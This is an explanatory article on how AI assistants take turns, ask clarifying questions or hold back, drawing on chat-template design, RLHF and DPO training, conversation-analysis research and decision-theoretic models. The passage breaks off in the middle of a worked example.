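# Conversational turn-taking and restraint as a trained behavior in AI assistants

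## What turn-taking and restraint mean for an AI assistant

Turn-taking is how people in a conversation settle who speaks when. A turn is one participant's stretch of talk, or one written message, up to the point where someone else may take over. The floor is the right to speak at a given moment. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude also take turns. For them, restraint means saying less than they could, by staying silent, asking first, or replying briefly and leaving the next step to the user. How much restraint an assistant shows depends heavily on training, in which developers adjust a language model (a program that predicts text) using examples and scores. It also depends on the software around the model, which controls when the model runs.

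### The chat format

An ordinary chat product runs the model once for every message the user sends. A chat template arranges this by turning the conversation into one long string of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a typical template. The template labels each message with a role, which is "system" for standing instructions, "user" for the person, or "assistant" for the model. It stops with an error if user and assistant messages do not alternate. Otherwise, it adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model writes text until it produces a marker that ends the turn.

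The model controls the length of its message because it produces the marker that ends it. It doesn't control whether or when it sends one, because the template opens its turn before it starts generating. It could in principle end the turn immediately, but most users would take an empty message for a fault. The strict template also rules out two user messages in a row, which is how many people text, so the software has to merge them or have the model answer each one.

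The format also limits what the model can notice. *Interaction Models*, an announcement from the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that today's general-purpose models take in nothing new while the user is typing or while the model is generating a response. Such a model cannot tell that the user has started a second message. The system it announces splits input and output into 200-millisecond slices, so silences become part of the model's input.

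Developers who keep the ordinary format can still let a model stay silent, usually through a silent token, a special output that records the model's decision to say nothing at that point. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions that message people unprompted, describes a program called dylan-heartbeat in which the model must write a silent token to stay quiet. The program sends anything else to the user's phone without review. Some other programs in the study take part of the decision away from the model. One holds notifications during quiet hours, and another pauses contact after the user says goodbye. Full-duplex speech models, which can listen and speak at the same time, don't need a silent token because, as *People Making Conversation* (2026) notes, nothing forces them to respond.

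A model that has the option to stay silent may not use it. *InteractionBench* (2026) tests systems that watch a video stream and should speak only at the right moments. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 5.9 on the benchmark's measure of keeping silent when software polled it repeatedly, and 11.0 when it ran inside a controller from another system, JoyAI-VL. JoyAI-VL with its own model scored 25.9. Changing the model inside the controller therefore made a larger difference than adding the controller.

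### Four moves

An assistant that can stay silent has four options: answer, ask a question, reply briefly and let the user lead, or say nothing. Suppose a person writes, "Can you help with my cover letter? I keep getting rejected." This is an incomplete request, meaning that it leaves out something the assistant needs to answer it as the user intends. The person has not attached a letter, named a job, or said at what stage the rejections come.

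The assistant can answer anyway. It might write a model letter with blanks for the job title and company, then add advice on opening lines. This gives someone who wanted a template what they need in one exchange, but someone who wanted to know what is wrong with a letter they already have gets several hundred words about a different letter.

The assistant can instead ask a clarifying question to learn what the user means before answering. "Are you hearing no before or after the interview?" may be a better question than the obvious "Can you paste the letter and the job ad?", because someone who regularly gets interviews probably has a letter that works. Either question requires the user to send another message, and a poorly chosen one does so without helping the assistant answer.

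A brief reply might be: "Yes, gladly. That sounds discouraging. Send me what you have, or tell me how it's been going." It differs from a clarifying question in who has the initiative, meaning who decides what to discuss next. A clarifying question sets the next topic, and the user must answer the question or avoid it. After the brief reply, the user decides whether to talk about the letter or about being turned down.

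In most one-to-one chats, an assistant that stayed silent would seem broken. Silence makes sense, though, when a user has pressed send too early and is still pasting in a letter, or when a message in a group chat is meant for someone else. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces written instructions for an agent in a group chat. Under these instructions, the agent should respond when someone mentions it or asks it a question, and stay silent by outputting a fixed marker when people are only bantering or someone has already answered.

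Real replies mix these moves. For example, an assistant may draft a letter and then ask for the job ad. Other designers divide the choices differently. The spoken system in *Enabling Proactive Spoken Turns via a Generalized Style-Aware Full-Duplex Framework* (2026) can respond in full, interrupt, wait, or give a backchannel, which is a brief signal such as "mm-hm" that shows attention without taking a turn. It has no separate action for asking a question.

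### How developers train an assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Some of this text is conversation, such as forum threads and interviews, but the model isn't assigned the role of any speaker. The resulting base model continues text instead of replying to it. In Lambert's example, a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may go on to ask for the capital of Germany. Given the cover-letter message, it could just as well continue the applicant's complaint as respond to it.

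Supervised fine-tuning teaches the base model to reply. Developers show it example conversations in the chat template and have it predict tokens as before, except that they mask the user's messages. The model still reads those messages as context, but it isn't corrected for predicting them badly, so it learns only the assistant's side. In a conversation with several exchanges, developers can train on every assistant message or only the last. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) documents both choices for two versions of the same model. Developers can also mask the assistant's messages instead. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trains on the user's messages and the marker that ends them to produce a user simulator, a language model that plays the user so that developers can train or test an assistant without people.

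OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method others copied, used roughly 10,000 fine-tuning examples. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used 2.1 million, according to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). A model learns turn-taking from what the assistant does in these examples. If nearly every opening request receives a full answer, the model learns to give full answers. The ordinary format also includes no examples in which the assistant leaves a user message unanswered.

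Preference data comes next. To produce it, a rater reads the conversation so far and judges which of two or more candidate replies to the latest message is better. Lambert reports that collectors normally gather this judgment only for the final message of a conversation, though some gather it at every reply and continue with the one the rater chose. For the cover-letter message, the two candidates might be a finished template and the question "Can you paste the letter?" The rater has to choose between them without seeing the letter the user would have pasted in answer to the question.

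Some preference pairs are labeled without anyone judging the replies. *TurnWise* (2026), which adds conversations with several exchanges to Olmo 3's training, pairs a strong model's reply with a weak model's, such as GPT-4.1's with GPT-3.5 Turbo's, and marks the strong model's as preferred. Such a pair favors asking a question only if the stronger model happened to ask one.

Developers then train a reward model on the preference data. It reads a conversation with a response and returns a single number. The standard version assumes that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

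$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the template scores one point above the clarifying question, the reward model predicts that raters would choose the template about 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices, so the scores also reflect any habits the raters had, such as preferring longer answers.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant writes responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. With $x$ for the conversation so far, $y$ for the response and $\pi$ for the model in training, the aim is to maximize

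$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The second term penalizes drift from the model that training started with, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert stresses how much standard RLHF differs from reinforcement learning in robotics or games, where each action changes the situation the learner faces next. In standard RLHF, one prompt and one response make up the whole episode, and the response does not determine the next prompt. The reward is single-turn, meaning that it scores one response without taking into account what happens afterwards. A clarifying question is useful because of the user's reply and the better answer that follows, but both fall outside the episode. The question can still score well, but only if the reward model has learned from raters to score such questions highly.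 A multi-turn reward depends on how the conversation goes after the response, so it requires a user, often a simulated one, to continue the conversation.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs and skips the separate reward model. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, it minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

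where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the reward model. Each fraction measures how much more likely a response has become since training began, and the loss falls as the chosen response gains on the rejected one. DPO is cheaper and simpler to run, but it sees no more of the conversation than the reward model did. Developers can change the pairs, however. The team behind *Olmo 3* (2025) added pairs from longer conversations and adjusted the lengths of responses in the data to encourage concise replies.

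A newer step, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, which is possible for a math problem but not for a cover letter. If the model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, it gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. The problem is complete, and there is no user to reply to the model. A response that asks a question gets no reward because it contains no final answer to check. Developers can write a different rule. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a small model on a mix that includes questions the given information cannot settle, and on those questions it rewards the model both for declining to answer and for correctly explaining what is wrong or missing.

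The order of the training steps varies. Olmo 3 went through fine-tuning, then DPO, then checkable tasks, while *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) reports putting the checkable tasks before DPO. Leading commercial models go through many rounds of training, and their makers do not publish the details. So if one of these assistants seldom asks questions, an outsider cannot tell from that habit alone which step produced it.

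### Restraint, refusal and abstention

An assistant shows restraint when it has something useful to say now but holds back all or part of it because the conversation may go better that way, and the task stays open. Refusal and abstention also give the user less than they asked for, but for different reasons. An assistant refuses when it could do the task but will not, usually because of possible harm, as when a job applicant wants a letter that claims a medical license they do not hold. It abstains when it has no reliable answer, as when the applicant asks why a particular recruiter turned them down last week, which the assistant cannot know.

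Researchers define abstention differently, and some definitions group distinct behaviors together. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey, defines it as the refusal to answer a query, which covers both "I don't know" and a refusal over harm. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) limits it to withholding a definitive answer when the model cannot reliably resolve the query. The automatic grader in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts requests for clarification as abstentions, along with replies that lay out several perspectives. This grader would score "Can you paste the letter?" and "I can't help with that without more information" the same, although the first moves the task forward and the second may end it. A high abstention score is therefore weak evidence that a model asks good questions.

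Refusal rates have a similar weakness. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (2026), judges labeled how eight model configurations replied to a user whose abuse escalated over five turns. Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5 both said they remained available in every reply at the fifth turn, and neither ended the conversation, so a test that recorded only whether the assistant ended the conversation would have scored them the same. But Grok 4.5 continued with the task in 92 percent of those replies, compared with 17 percent for Claude Opus 4.8.

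### Kinds of evidence

Tests of restraint differ in whether the assistant's choice can affect the rest of the conversation. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on longer conversations, separates static tests from interactive ones. A static test fixes the transcript in advance and judges the next reply. In an interactive test, the model's reply affects the response it gets, so a question can bring out a missing fact. Only an interactive test can show whether asking for the cover letter led to better help, and its result is only as good as the person or simulator giving the responses.

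| Evidence | What researchers do | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings of human talk | Time and classify turns, pauses and overlaps | How do people share the floor, and when do they hold back? |
| Decision theory | Compare the expected value of each move under stated assumptions | When is asking or waiting worth its cost? |
| Preference data | Examine which responses raters and reward models favor | Which moves does training reward? |
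| Records of deployed assistants | Count moves in chat logs and read companies' published rules | What do assistants do with real users, and what do their makers intend? |
| Simulated conversations | Give models incomplete requests and let a user simulator reply | Do current models notice what is missing, and does asking improve the result? |
| Training experiments in text and speech | Change the data or the reward and compare the resulting models | Does a given change in training cause more restraint, and at what cost? |
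| Experiments with people | Have participants use assistants that behave differently | Do people get better results, and do they like the assistant more or less? |

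## How people share the floor in recorded conversation

People in conversation seldom decide in advance who will speak, in what order or for how long, but they mostly speak one at a time, and the next speaker usually starts within a fraction of a second. *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, 1974) proposed a short set of rules that would produce this pattern. It became a founding text of conversation analysis, a field that grew out of sociology and studies recordings of everyday talk. Turn-taking researchers still start from the paper, including those who think it is partly wrong.

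### Working from recordings

Conversation analysts record talk that would have taken place anyway, such as phone calls and family dinners, and study it case by case. Their transcripts keep details that a journalist would remove. A number in parentheses gives the length of a silence in seconds, to the nearest tenth. A bracket marks where a second voice comes in, colons mark a stretched sound, and a dash marks a word the speaker breaks off. Punctuation shows intonation rather than grammar, so a question can end in a period.

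The analysts work out what a turn was doing by looking at how the next speaker responded to it. Suppose one person says "It's cold in here" and another answers "Sorry, I'll shut the window." The second speaker has treated the remark as a complaint, and if the first speaker didn't mean it as one, they can say so next. Sacks and colleagues use these responses to check their own readings, since people in conversation have to show one another how they understood the previous turn. The Schegloff Media Archive has put clips of the 1974 paper's recordings online, so readers can also check the transcripts by listening. The paper describes some events as common and others as brief but gives no figures, which later researchers had to supply.

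### The turn-taking rules

Speakers build turns out of units, each of which may be a sentence, a clause, a phrase or a single word. Listeners can usually tell roughly where a unit will end before it does. Someone who hears "If it rains on Saturday" expects a second clause and has some idea when it will be over. A person who gets the floor is entitled at first to one unit. The point where that unit could be complete is a transition-relevance place, meaning a place where a change of speaker becomes possible. There, three rules apply in order:

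1. If the current speaker has picked someone to speak next, for instance by asking that person a question, that person has both the right and the duty to speak, and nobody else does.
2. If the speaker has picked nobody, anyone else may start, and the first to start gets the turn.
3. If nobody else starts, the current speaker may go on but does not have to.

If the speaker does go on, the same rules apply again at the next transition-relevance place, and so on until someone else takes over.

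The order of the rules prevents two people from having an equal claim to one turn. If Ana could pick Ben while Cleo was just as free to pick herself, Ben and Cleo would both be entitled to speak. The order also means that a speaker who wants to choose who goes next has to do so before the first transition-relevance place, because from then on anyone may come in.

In the invented example below, three friends are sitting in a kitchen.

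| Line | Speaker | Talk or silence | What the rules provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | "Ben, did you book the train?" | Ana picks Ben (rule 1) |
| 2 | | (1.0) | Only Ben should speak |
| 3 | Ben | "Not yet." | Ben answers and picks nobody |
| 4 | | (1.0) | Anyone may start |
| 5 | Cleo | "The early one's cheaper." | Cleo picks herself (rule 2) |
| 6 | | (1.0) | Anyone may start, but nobody does |
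| 7 | Cleo | "It leaves at six, though." | Cleo goes on (rule 3) |
| 8 | | (14.0) | Anyone may start, but nobody does |
| 9 | Ana | "This tea's gone cold." | Ana picks herself (rule 2) |

The silences in lines 2, 4 and 6 are equally long, but the friends would hear them differently. Line 2 is a pause. It follows a question to Ben, so it counts as a delay in his answer, and Cleo would be speaking out of turn if she filled it. Line 4 is a gap, a silence between turns that any of the three could end. Line 6 also begins as a gap, but it becomes a pause within Cleo's turn once she resumes. Line 8 begins as a gap too and grows into a lapse, in which everyone has passed up the chance to speak and the talk has stopped for now. Nobody has broken a rule, because rules 2 and 3 allow people to speak but don't require it. In one of the 1974 recordings, two people chat about shoes and a sweater, with silences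 of 14 and 90 seconds.

The turn-taking rules have different effects depending on how many people are talking. Two people alternate, so mainly the length of their turns varies, and a listener can let a transition-relevance place pass and still be sure of getting the next turn. With three or more people, someone else may take the turn, so anyone who wants it has to start early, and speakers keep their turns short so they can finish before someone else starts.

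Sacks and colleagues also compare conversation with debates and ceremonies, where participants know the order of speakers beforehand. They observe that turns get longer as people fix more of the order in advance. An ordinary chat product fixes the whole order, and its messages are long, but raters' preference for longer answers could explain the length equally well.

### Why short gaps require early planning

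Stivers, Enfield and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, timed responses to yes-or-no questions in video recordings from ten languages. The average response came 208 milliseconds after the question ended, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. Japanese speakers were fastest, at 7 milliseconds on average, and Danish speakers slowest, at 469. Each language's average fell within about a quarter of a second of the overall mean. In all ten languages, people responded faster when confirming something than when denying it, and faster when the questioner was looking at them.

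These figures depend partly on what researchers count as a response. Stivers and colleagues included nods and audible breaths that came before the first word, and put the English average at 236 milliseconds. Older studies of English had found 410 to 480 milliseconds. *Human turn-taking development* cites a newer comparison of 24 languages that found an average of 59 milliseconds. Yes-or-no questions are also just one kind of turn, although *The intersection of turn-taking and repair* reports that their timing in a Dutch sample did not differ significantly from that of other changes of speaker.

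A typical gap of around 200 milliseconds is too short for a person to hear a turn finish and only then prepare a reply. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, compare it with experiments in which people name pictures. Naming one takes about 600 milliseconds:

- 175 to settle on the concept
- 75 to find the word
- 80 to retrieve its sounds
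- 125 to arrange them into syllables
- 145 to prepare the movements of speech

Someone who needs all 600 milliseconds to prepare and speaks after a gap of 200 must have started preparing at least 400 milliseconds before the other person stopped. A sentence describing a simple scene takes about 1,500 milliseconds to prepare, so the speaker would have to start about 1,300 milliseconds before the other person stopped. In the phone calls that Levinson and Torreira analyzed, half of all stretches of speech were shorter than that, lasting less than 1,227 milliseconds.

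Levinson and Torreira conclude that listeners work out early what kind of turn they are hearing, plan a reply while it continues, and hold the reply until they detect that the turn is ending. *Timing in Conversation* gives the example of a café customer who hears "What can" and already knows enough to prepare an order. A quiz experiment by Bögels and colleagues, which Levinson and Torreira describe, gives more direct evidence. Some questions revealed the answer early ("Which character, also called 007, appears in the famous movies?") and others only at the end ("Which character from the famous movies, is also called 007?"). Recordings of brain activity showed signs of speech planning within half a second of the point where the answer became available, even when the question continued well past that point. The researchers identified these signs by comparing people who had to answer with people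 who only had to remember the questions.

The phoneticians Heldner and Edlund doubt that the timing of speaker changes proves that listeners predict the end of a turn. In the recordings they studied, fewer than 1 percent of speaker changes had neither gap nor overlap, and 41 to 45 percent came after a gap of more than 200 milliseconds. They argue that in those slower cases the second speaker could simply have reacted to the silence. Levinson and Torreira reply that 200 milliseconds is far too low a threshold. Consonants such as "p" and "t" contain silences of up to 180 milliseconds, so a listener needs about 200 milliseconds to recognize that speech has stopped. Choosing between two prepared replies takes another 350, for a total of 550 milliseconds. Since 70 to 82 percent of speaker changes in the same recordings came within 500 milliseconds, reaction to silence can explain only a minority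 of them. This argument is weaker against Heldner and Edlund's other suggestion, that listeners react to changes in pitch or rhythm just before the end of a turn. Levinson and Torreira accept that such cues play a part, but they think the cues trigger a reply the listener has already planned.

People expect fast answers, so they draw conclusions from a slow one. Gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tend to come before unwelcome responses, such as turning down an invitation. In one phone call that Levinson and Torreira quote, a man asks whether the other person will be in the office on Monday, and after two seconds of silence he says "Probably not" himself.

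### How listeners decline the floor

If speakers are entitled to one unit at a time, a story needs the listener's cooperation, which the speaker can ask for in advance. "I forgot to tell you the two best things that happened to me today" is a complete sentence, and a friend who replies "What were they?" has agreed to a longer turn. During the story, the listener lets transition-relevance places pass, often with a backchannel such as "mm-hm." In one of Levinson and Torreira's examples, a woman tells how Vera got off the phone with her mother very upset, and her listener says only "mm hm" after each installment.

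A backchannel is therefore a form of restraint, because the listener could take a turn but instead encourages the speaker to continue. It often overlaps with the speaker's words, but people do not treat it as an interruption. Levinson and Torreira measured overlap in 348 English phone conversations, about 38 hours of talk. One person was speaking 77 percent of the time, nobody 19.2 percent, and both 3.8 percent. Overlap occurred in 30 percent of speaker changes, but half of those overlaps lasted less than 205 milliseconds. In a random sample of 200 overlaps of all kinds, 73 percent involved a backchannel or a brief word of agreement.

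### Repair

Repair is how people deal with problems in speaking, hearing or understanding. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977), in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, prefer this word to "correction" because there need not be a mistake, as when a speaker says "a girl named, uh" and searches for the name. The paper distinguishes the person who starts a repair from the person who completes it, since they are often different people. In one recording, Ken asks whether Al is here today and Dan says yes. Two seconds later Roger asks, "He is?" and Dan answers, "Well he was." Roger started the repair, and Dan completed it by changing his own statement.

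Speakers repair their own talk much more often than others repair it for them, and they also have more opportunities to do so. A speaker can fix a problem within the turn, just after it, or after the other person's next turn, whereas the other person mostly has to wait for the turn to end. When listeners step in, they often only point to the problem and leave the speaker to fix it. Schegloff and colleagues call this pattern a preference for self-correction, but state explicitly that "preference" refers to how conversation is organized and not to anyone's motives, so the pattern does not show that people are being tactful, though they may be.

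*Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) reports how often listeners ask for repair, meaning help with something they didn't hear or understand. In 48.5 hours of informal talk among families and friends, in 12 languages including Argentine Sign Language, listeners made 2,053 requests, or one every 1.4 minutes. The same three types appeared in every language. If someone says, "Sibbie's sister had a baby boy," the listener can ask "Huh?", which doesn't specify the problem, "Who?", which asks about one part, or "She had a boy?", which offers an interpretation for the speaker to confirm.

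People generally chose the most specific type they could. The open type had an estimated probability of 39 percent under ordinary conditions and 78 percent when noise had interfered with the original turn. Its probability fell below 20 percent when the listener had already asked once and still had a problem. "Huh?" is the easiest request to make, but it may make the speaker repeat all six words about Sibbie's sister. The speaker can answer "Who?" in two words, and the question also shows that the listener heard the rest. On average, the request and the solution together were about as long as the turn they repaired.

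### Grounding and joint effort

Grounding includes repairing failed understanding, but also routinely confirming that understanding has succeeded. In *Grounding in communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) hold that any joint activity depends on common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that people share and must update from moment to moment. On this account, saying something is only half of a contribution. The other person still has to accept it, which they can do by saying "uh huh" or just continuing to pay attention, according to AcaWiki's summary of the chapter.

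How much checking people do depends on the effort it requires from both of them. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, studied how pairs of people agree on what a phrase refers to and proposed that they try to minimize their joint effort. A person who wants a particular plate can say "the blue one" and let the other ask "The big one?" if there is any doubt. This usually takes less work than composing a description that nobody could misunderstand. Dingemanse and colleagues' results fit this principle well, since listeners put more work into a request for clarification when that saves the speaker a longer repetition.

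The effort of checking for understanding also depends on the medium. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan writes that people say more in email and letters before looking for a sign of understanding than they do in speech. Asking "okay so far?" takes almost no effort face to face, but by letter it could delay the conversation for days.

### How general the rules are

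Some communities may not avoid overlap as the rules predict. *Turn‐Taking and Vocal Coordination in Mother–Child Mixed‐Hearing Dyads* cites ethnographic reports that Italian speakers tolerate simultaneous talk more than others do, and *The Origin of Protoconversation* cites research in which female friends were more likely to overlap. If people in some settings regularly talk at once and nobody minds, "one at a time" is a local custom. Levinson and Torreira's figure of 3.8 percent cannot rule this out, because it comes only from English phone calls. In the ten-language study, Italian speakers responded after 309 milliseconds on average, later than English speakers, but the delay before an answer is a poor measure of how much people talk over each other in a lively group.

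The evidence on silence is firmer. *Expanded transition spaces* reports that in Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, the gap between question and answer averaged 750 milliseconds in a sample of 62, and about half of all silences lasted more than 900 milliseconds. An outsider who took a 700-millisecond gap as a sign of reluctance would misread many ordinary Garrwa answers. Garrwa speakers could still follow the turn-taking rules in the same order but allow more time at each step.

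A more basic limit is that the rules describe what people do and hold one another to, not whether it is good. A tutor who waits five seconds after asking a question breaks with ordinary timing, but the wait may help the student think. Likewise, the preference for self-correction is no reason for an assistant to stay silent when a user has typed a dangerous dose of a medicine. Also, most of the recordings are of friends and families chatting, while people often come to an assistant with a task.

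### What carries over to an assistant

The timing results apply only to assistants that talk. A spoken assistant that takes 700 milliseconds to say "yes" could sound reluctant to an English speaker, although none of these recordings includes a machine. Conversation analysts have since begun to study voice agents directly. In typed chat, pressing send marks the end of a turn, so the reader doesn't have to predict it. A delay might mean that the other person is thinking, typing or doing something else. Repair is also less reliable in writing. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* found that users of the discussion site often start repairs that nobody completes.

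The order of the rules does not depend on sound, and it suits group chats, where an assistant should let Maria answer a question addressed to her. When a message addresses nobody, rule 2 gives the turn to whoever starts first. People have a fairly equal chance of starting first, but a program that can reply within seconds would do so nearly every time. An assistant that followed the rule strictly would leave others few chances to speak, so it needs to show more restraint than the rules require of people.

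The rules apply to one-to-one chat mainly in how they limit length. A speaker gives the listener a chance to come in at the end of almost every sentence, but the reader of a 400-word message has to wait until it is finished or stop it partway. A short reply that leaves the next step to the user restores some of those chances.

The findings on repair suggest that assistants should ask specific questions. "Which job is the letter for?" is easier to answer than "Can you tell me more?", and it shows what the assistant has already understood. The rate of one request every 1.4 minutes is not a target for assistants, because it includes requests about words that people missed through noise or distraction, which is not a problem with typed messages. An assistant's question can also require the user to think about something new, such as who will read the letter, which a listener's "Who?" rarely does.

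The idea of joint effort also applies to assistants, but the effort is divided differently. Two people talking put similar effort into producing a sentence, whereas an assistant can write a page that requires almost nothing of the user except the time to read it. Nearly all the effort worth saving is therefore the user's. On this view, a clarifying question is worthwhile when answering it takes the user less effort, on average, than reading and correcting answers based on a wrong guess.

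## The theory of when to answer, ask or stay silent

Weighing the user's effort against the risk of a wrong guess is a problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. The usual method is to give each possible outcome a number for how good it is, called its utility, and then average the utilities for each option, weighted by probability. The best option is the one with the highest average, called its expected utility. This method gives definite rules for when an assistant should answer, ask or stay silent, but their quality depends on the accuracy of the utilities and probabilities used.

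### Acting, asking and doing nothing

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, compared acting, asking and doing nothing for LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's email program Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want the calendar or a new appointment. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for the user to edit.

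If $p$ is the probability that the user wants the appointment, the expected utility of acting is

$$EU(\text{act}) = p \, u(\text{act, wanted}) + (1-p) \, u(\text{act, unwanted})$$

The equations for asking and for doing nothing have the same form. Horvitz puts utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 but gives no numbers, so the values below are invented.

| Option | Utility if the user wants the appointment | Utility if not |
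|---|---|---|
| Create the appointment | 1 | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |

With these values, LookOut should do nothing when $p$ is below 0.4, ask when it is between 0.4 and 0.75, and act when it is above 0.75. If it could not ask, it would switch from doing nothing to acting at 0.56. Asking is best in the middle range because it is a little worse than acting when the user wants the appointment and much better when the user doesn't. But if asking were worth 0.2 less in both columns, it would never be the best option.

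The thresholds depend on the situation. The threshold for acting is higher when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted appointment then does more harm, and lower when the user is in a hurry and loses more if LookOut fails to help. Users could also set the utilities or the thresholds themselves.

Horvitz also recommends doing less, but doing it correctly, when the system is unsure. If LookOut could not work out a meeting's time, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user. A brief chat reply works in much the same way.

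### What a question is worth

LookOut always asked some version of "Do you want this?", but a clarifying question can be about anything, so an assistant must also choose which one to ask. *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) starts from the idea that a good question is one whose likely answer will be useful. Its example is a forum post from someone who needs help configuring Ubuntu, a Linux operating system. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question. Asking the make of the person's wifi card is less useful because the answer would probably not help solve the problem. Asking whether the person runs one exact version on one exact type of processor is too specific, because a "no" would rule out very little.

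For a post $p$ and a question $q$, their measure is

$$\text{value}(q \mid p) = \sum_{a} P(a \mid p, q) \; U(p + a)$$

where $a$ runs over the possible answers and $U(p+a)$ is how complete the post would be with that answer added. Rao and Daumé trained a model to estimate both parts from about 77,000 forum posts. They then tested it on 500 posts with ten candidate questions each, and two experts judged the candidates for each post. The model's top choice was a question that at least one expert had called the best for 27.7 percent of posts. A neural network with the same information but without this formula managed 25.2 percent, and random choice 17.5 percent. The advantage is small, and the differences between the neural models were not statistically significant when the researchers left out the question that someone had originally asked. The experts also seldom agreed on the best question,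 though they usually found each other's choice acceptable.

This measure ranks questions but can't show whether to ask one at all, because it leaves out what the user gets without a question and the burden of answering one. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes both. The value of information is the expected utility of the best response after hearing the user's answer, minus the expected utility of the best response now. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this idea to work from 1956 and 1966. The assistant should ask the question whose value most exceeds the burden of answering it, and should stop asking when no question's value exceeds that burden.

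An assistant gains no useful information by asking a question if it would respond the same way whatever the user answered. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) adds that such a question may still have a social effect, for example by being polite.

### A worked example

Suppose a user types, "How do I delete a page?" The page could be in a Word document (probability 0.5), in a PDF (0.3) or on a website (0.2). The right instructions score 1 and the wrong ones 0. Asking a question subtracts 0.1, and each extra set of instructions the user must read subtracts 0.15. If the assistant asks "Word, PDF or website?", the user always gives a clear answer.

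| Move | Calculation | Expected value | Value to a rater who sees only this message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess Word | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Give instructions for Word and PDF | 0.8 − 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Give all three sets of instructions | 1 − 2 × 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Ask which one | 1 − 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

Asking is best because the user's answer raises the value of the assistant's best response from 0.7, for giving all three sets of instructions, to 1. This gain of 0.3 is three times the 0.1 penalty for asking. A worse question, such as "Are you using Word?", would gain less. If the user says no, the assistant's best response is to give the instructions for both PDF and website, which is worth 0.85, so the question yields 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.825.

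To get a general rule, let $p$ be the probability of the likeliest reading and $c$ the cost of a question that settles the matter. Guessing yields $p$ and asking yields $1-c$, so asking is better when

$$1 - p > c$$

The assistant should ask when the chance of a wrong guess exceeds the penalty for asking. Here, it should ask if it is less than 90 percent sure.

This rule assumes that a right answer is worth 1. If it is worth $V$, the assistant should ask when its chance of guessing wrong exceeds $c/V$, where $c$ is the penalty for asking. In one of Dong and colleagues' tests, correctly guessing an animal was worth 1 and correctly diagnosing a disease was worth 10, so the two tasks need different confidence thresholds. If the penalty is 0.1, the assistant should ask about the animal when it has more than a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and about the disease when it has more than a 1 percent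 chance.

A benchmark that counts only right answers doesn't measure these costs. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) subtracts them from the score. Llama 4 Scout often identified what the user meant, but scored low because of its costs and penalties.

### Why single-turn rewards undervalue questions

The last column of the table gives the scores from a rater who sees only the next message and judges it by the help it contains. The question is the best move, but it gets 0 because it contains no instructions, and the three sets of instructions score highest with 0.7. A rater who assumes that the user means Word would prefer the bare guess, which is worth 1 on that assumption, and would also rank the question last.

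Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that this is why language models so often answer an ambiguous request by assuming one meaning. They suggest that annotators who see only the next message can't easily judge how useful a question is, and may prefer a complete answer that assumes too much. A careful rater could imagine the user's reply and the answer after it, but would have to score the question above 0.7 for help it hasn't yet produced. If raters don't do this, training makes questions rarer even though every step works as intended.

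Exams that mark answers only right or wrong create a similar problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that if such a grader gives no points for admitting uncertainty, some guess always has a higher expected score. Scoring one more exchange would credit a clarifying question for the better answer that comes right after it, but it wouldn't help an honest "I don't know," because no better answer follows.

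### When the user can correct a wrong guess

So far, a wrong guess has ended the conversation. In a chat, the user can write back, "No, I meant a PDF." If this correction costs 0.15 and always leads to the right instructions, guessing yields

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (1 - 0.15) = 0.925$$

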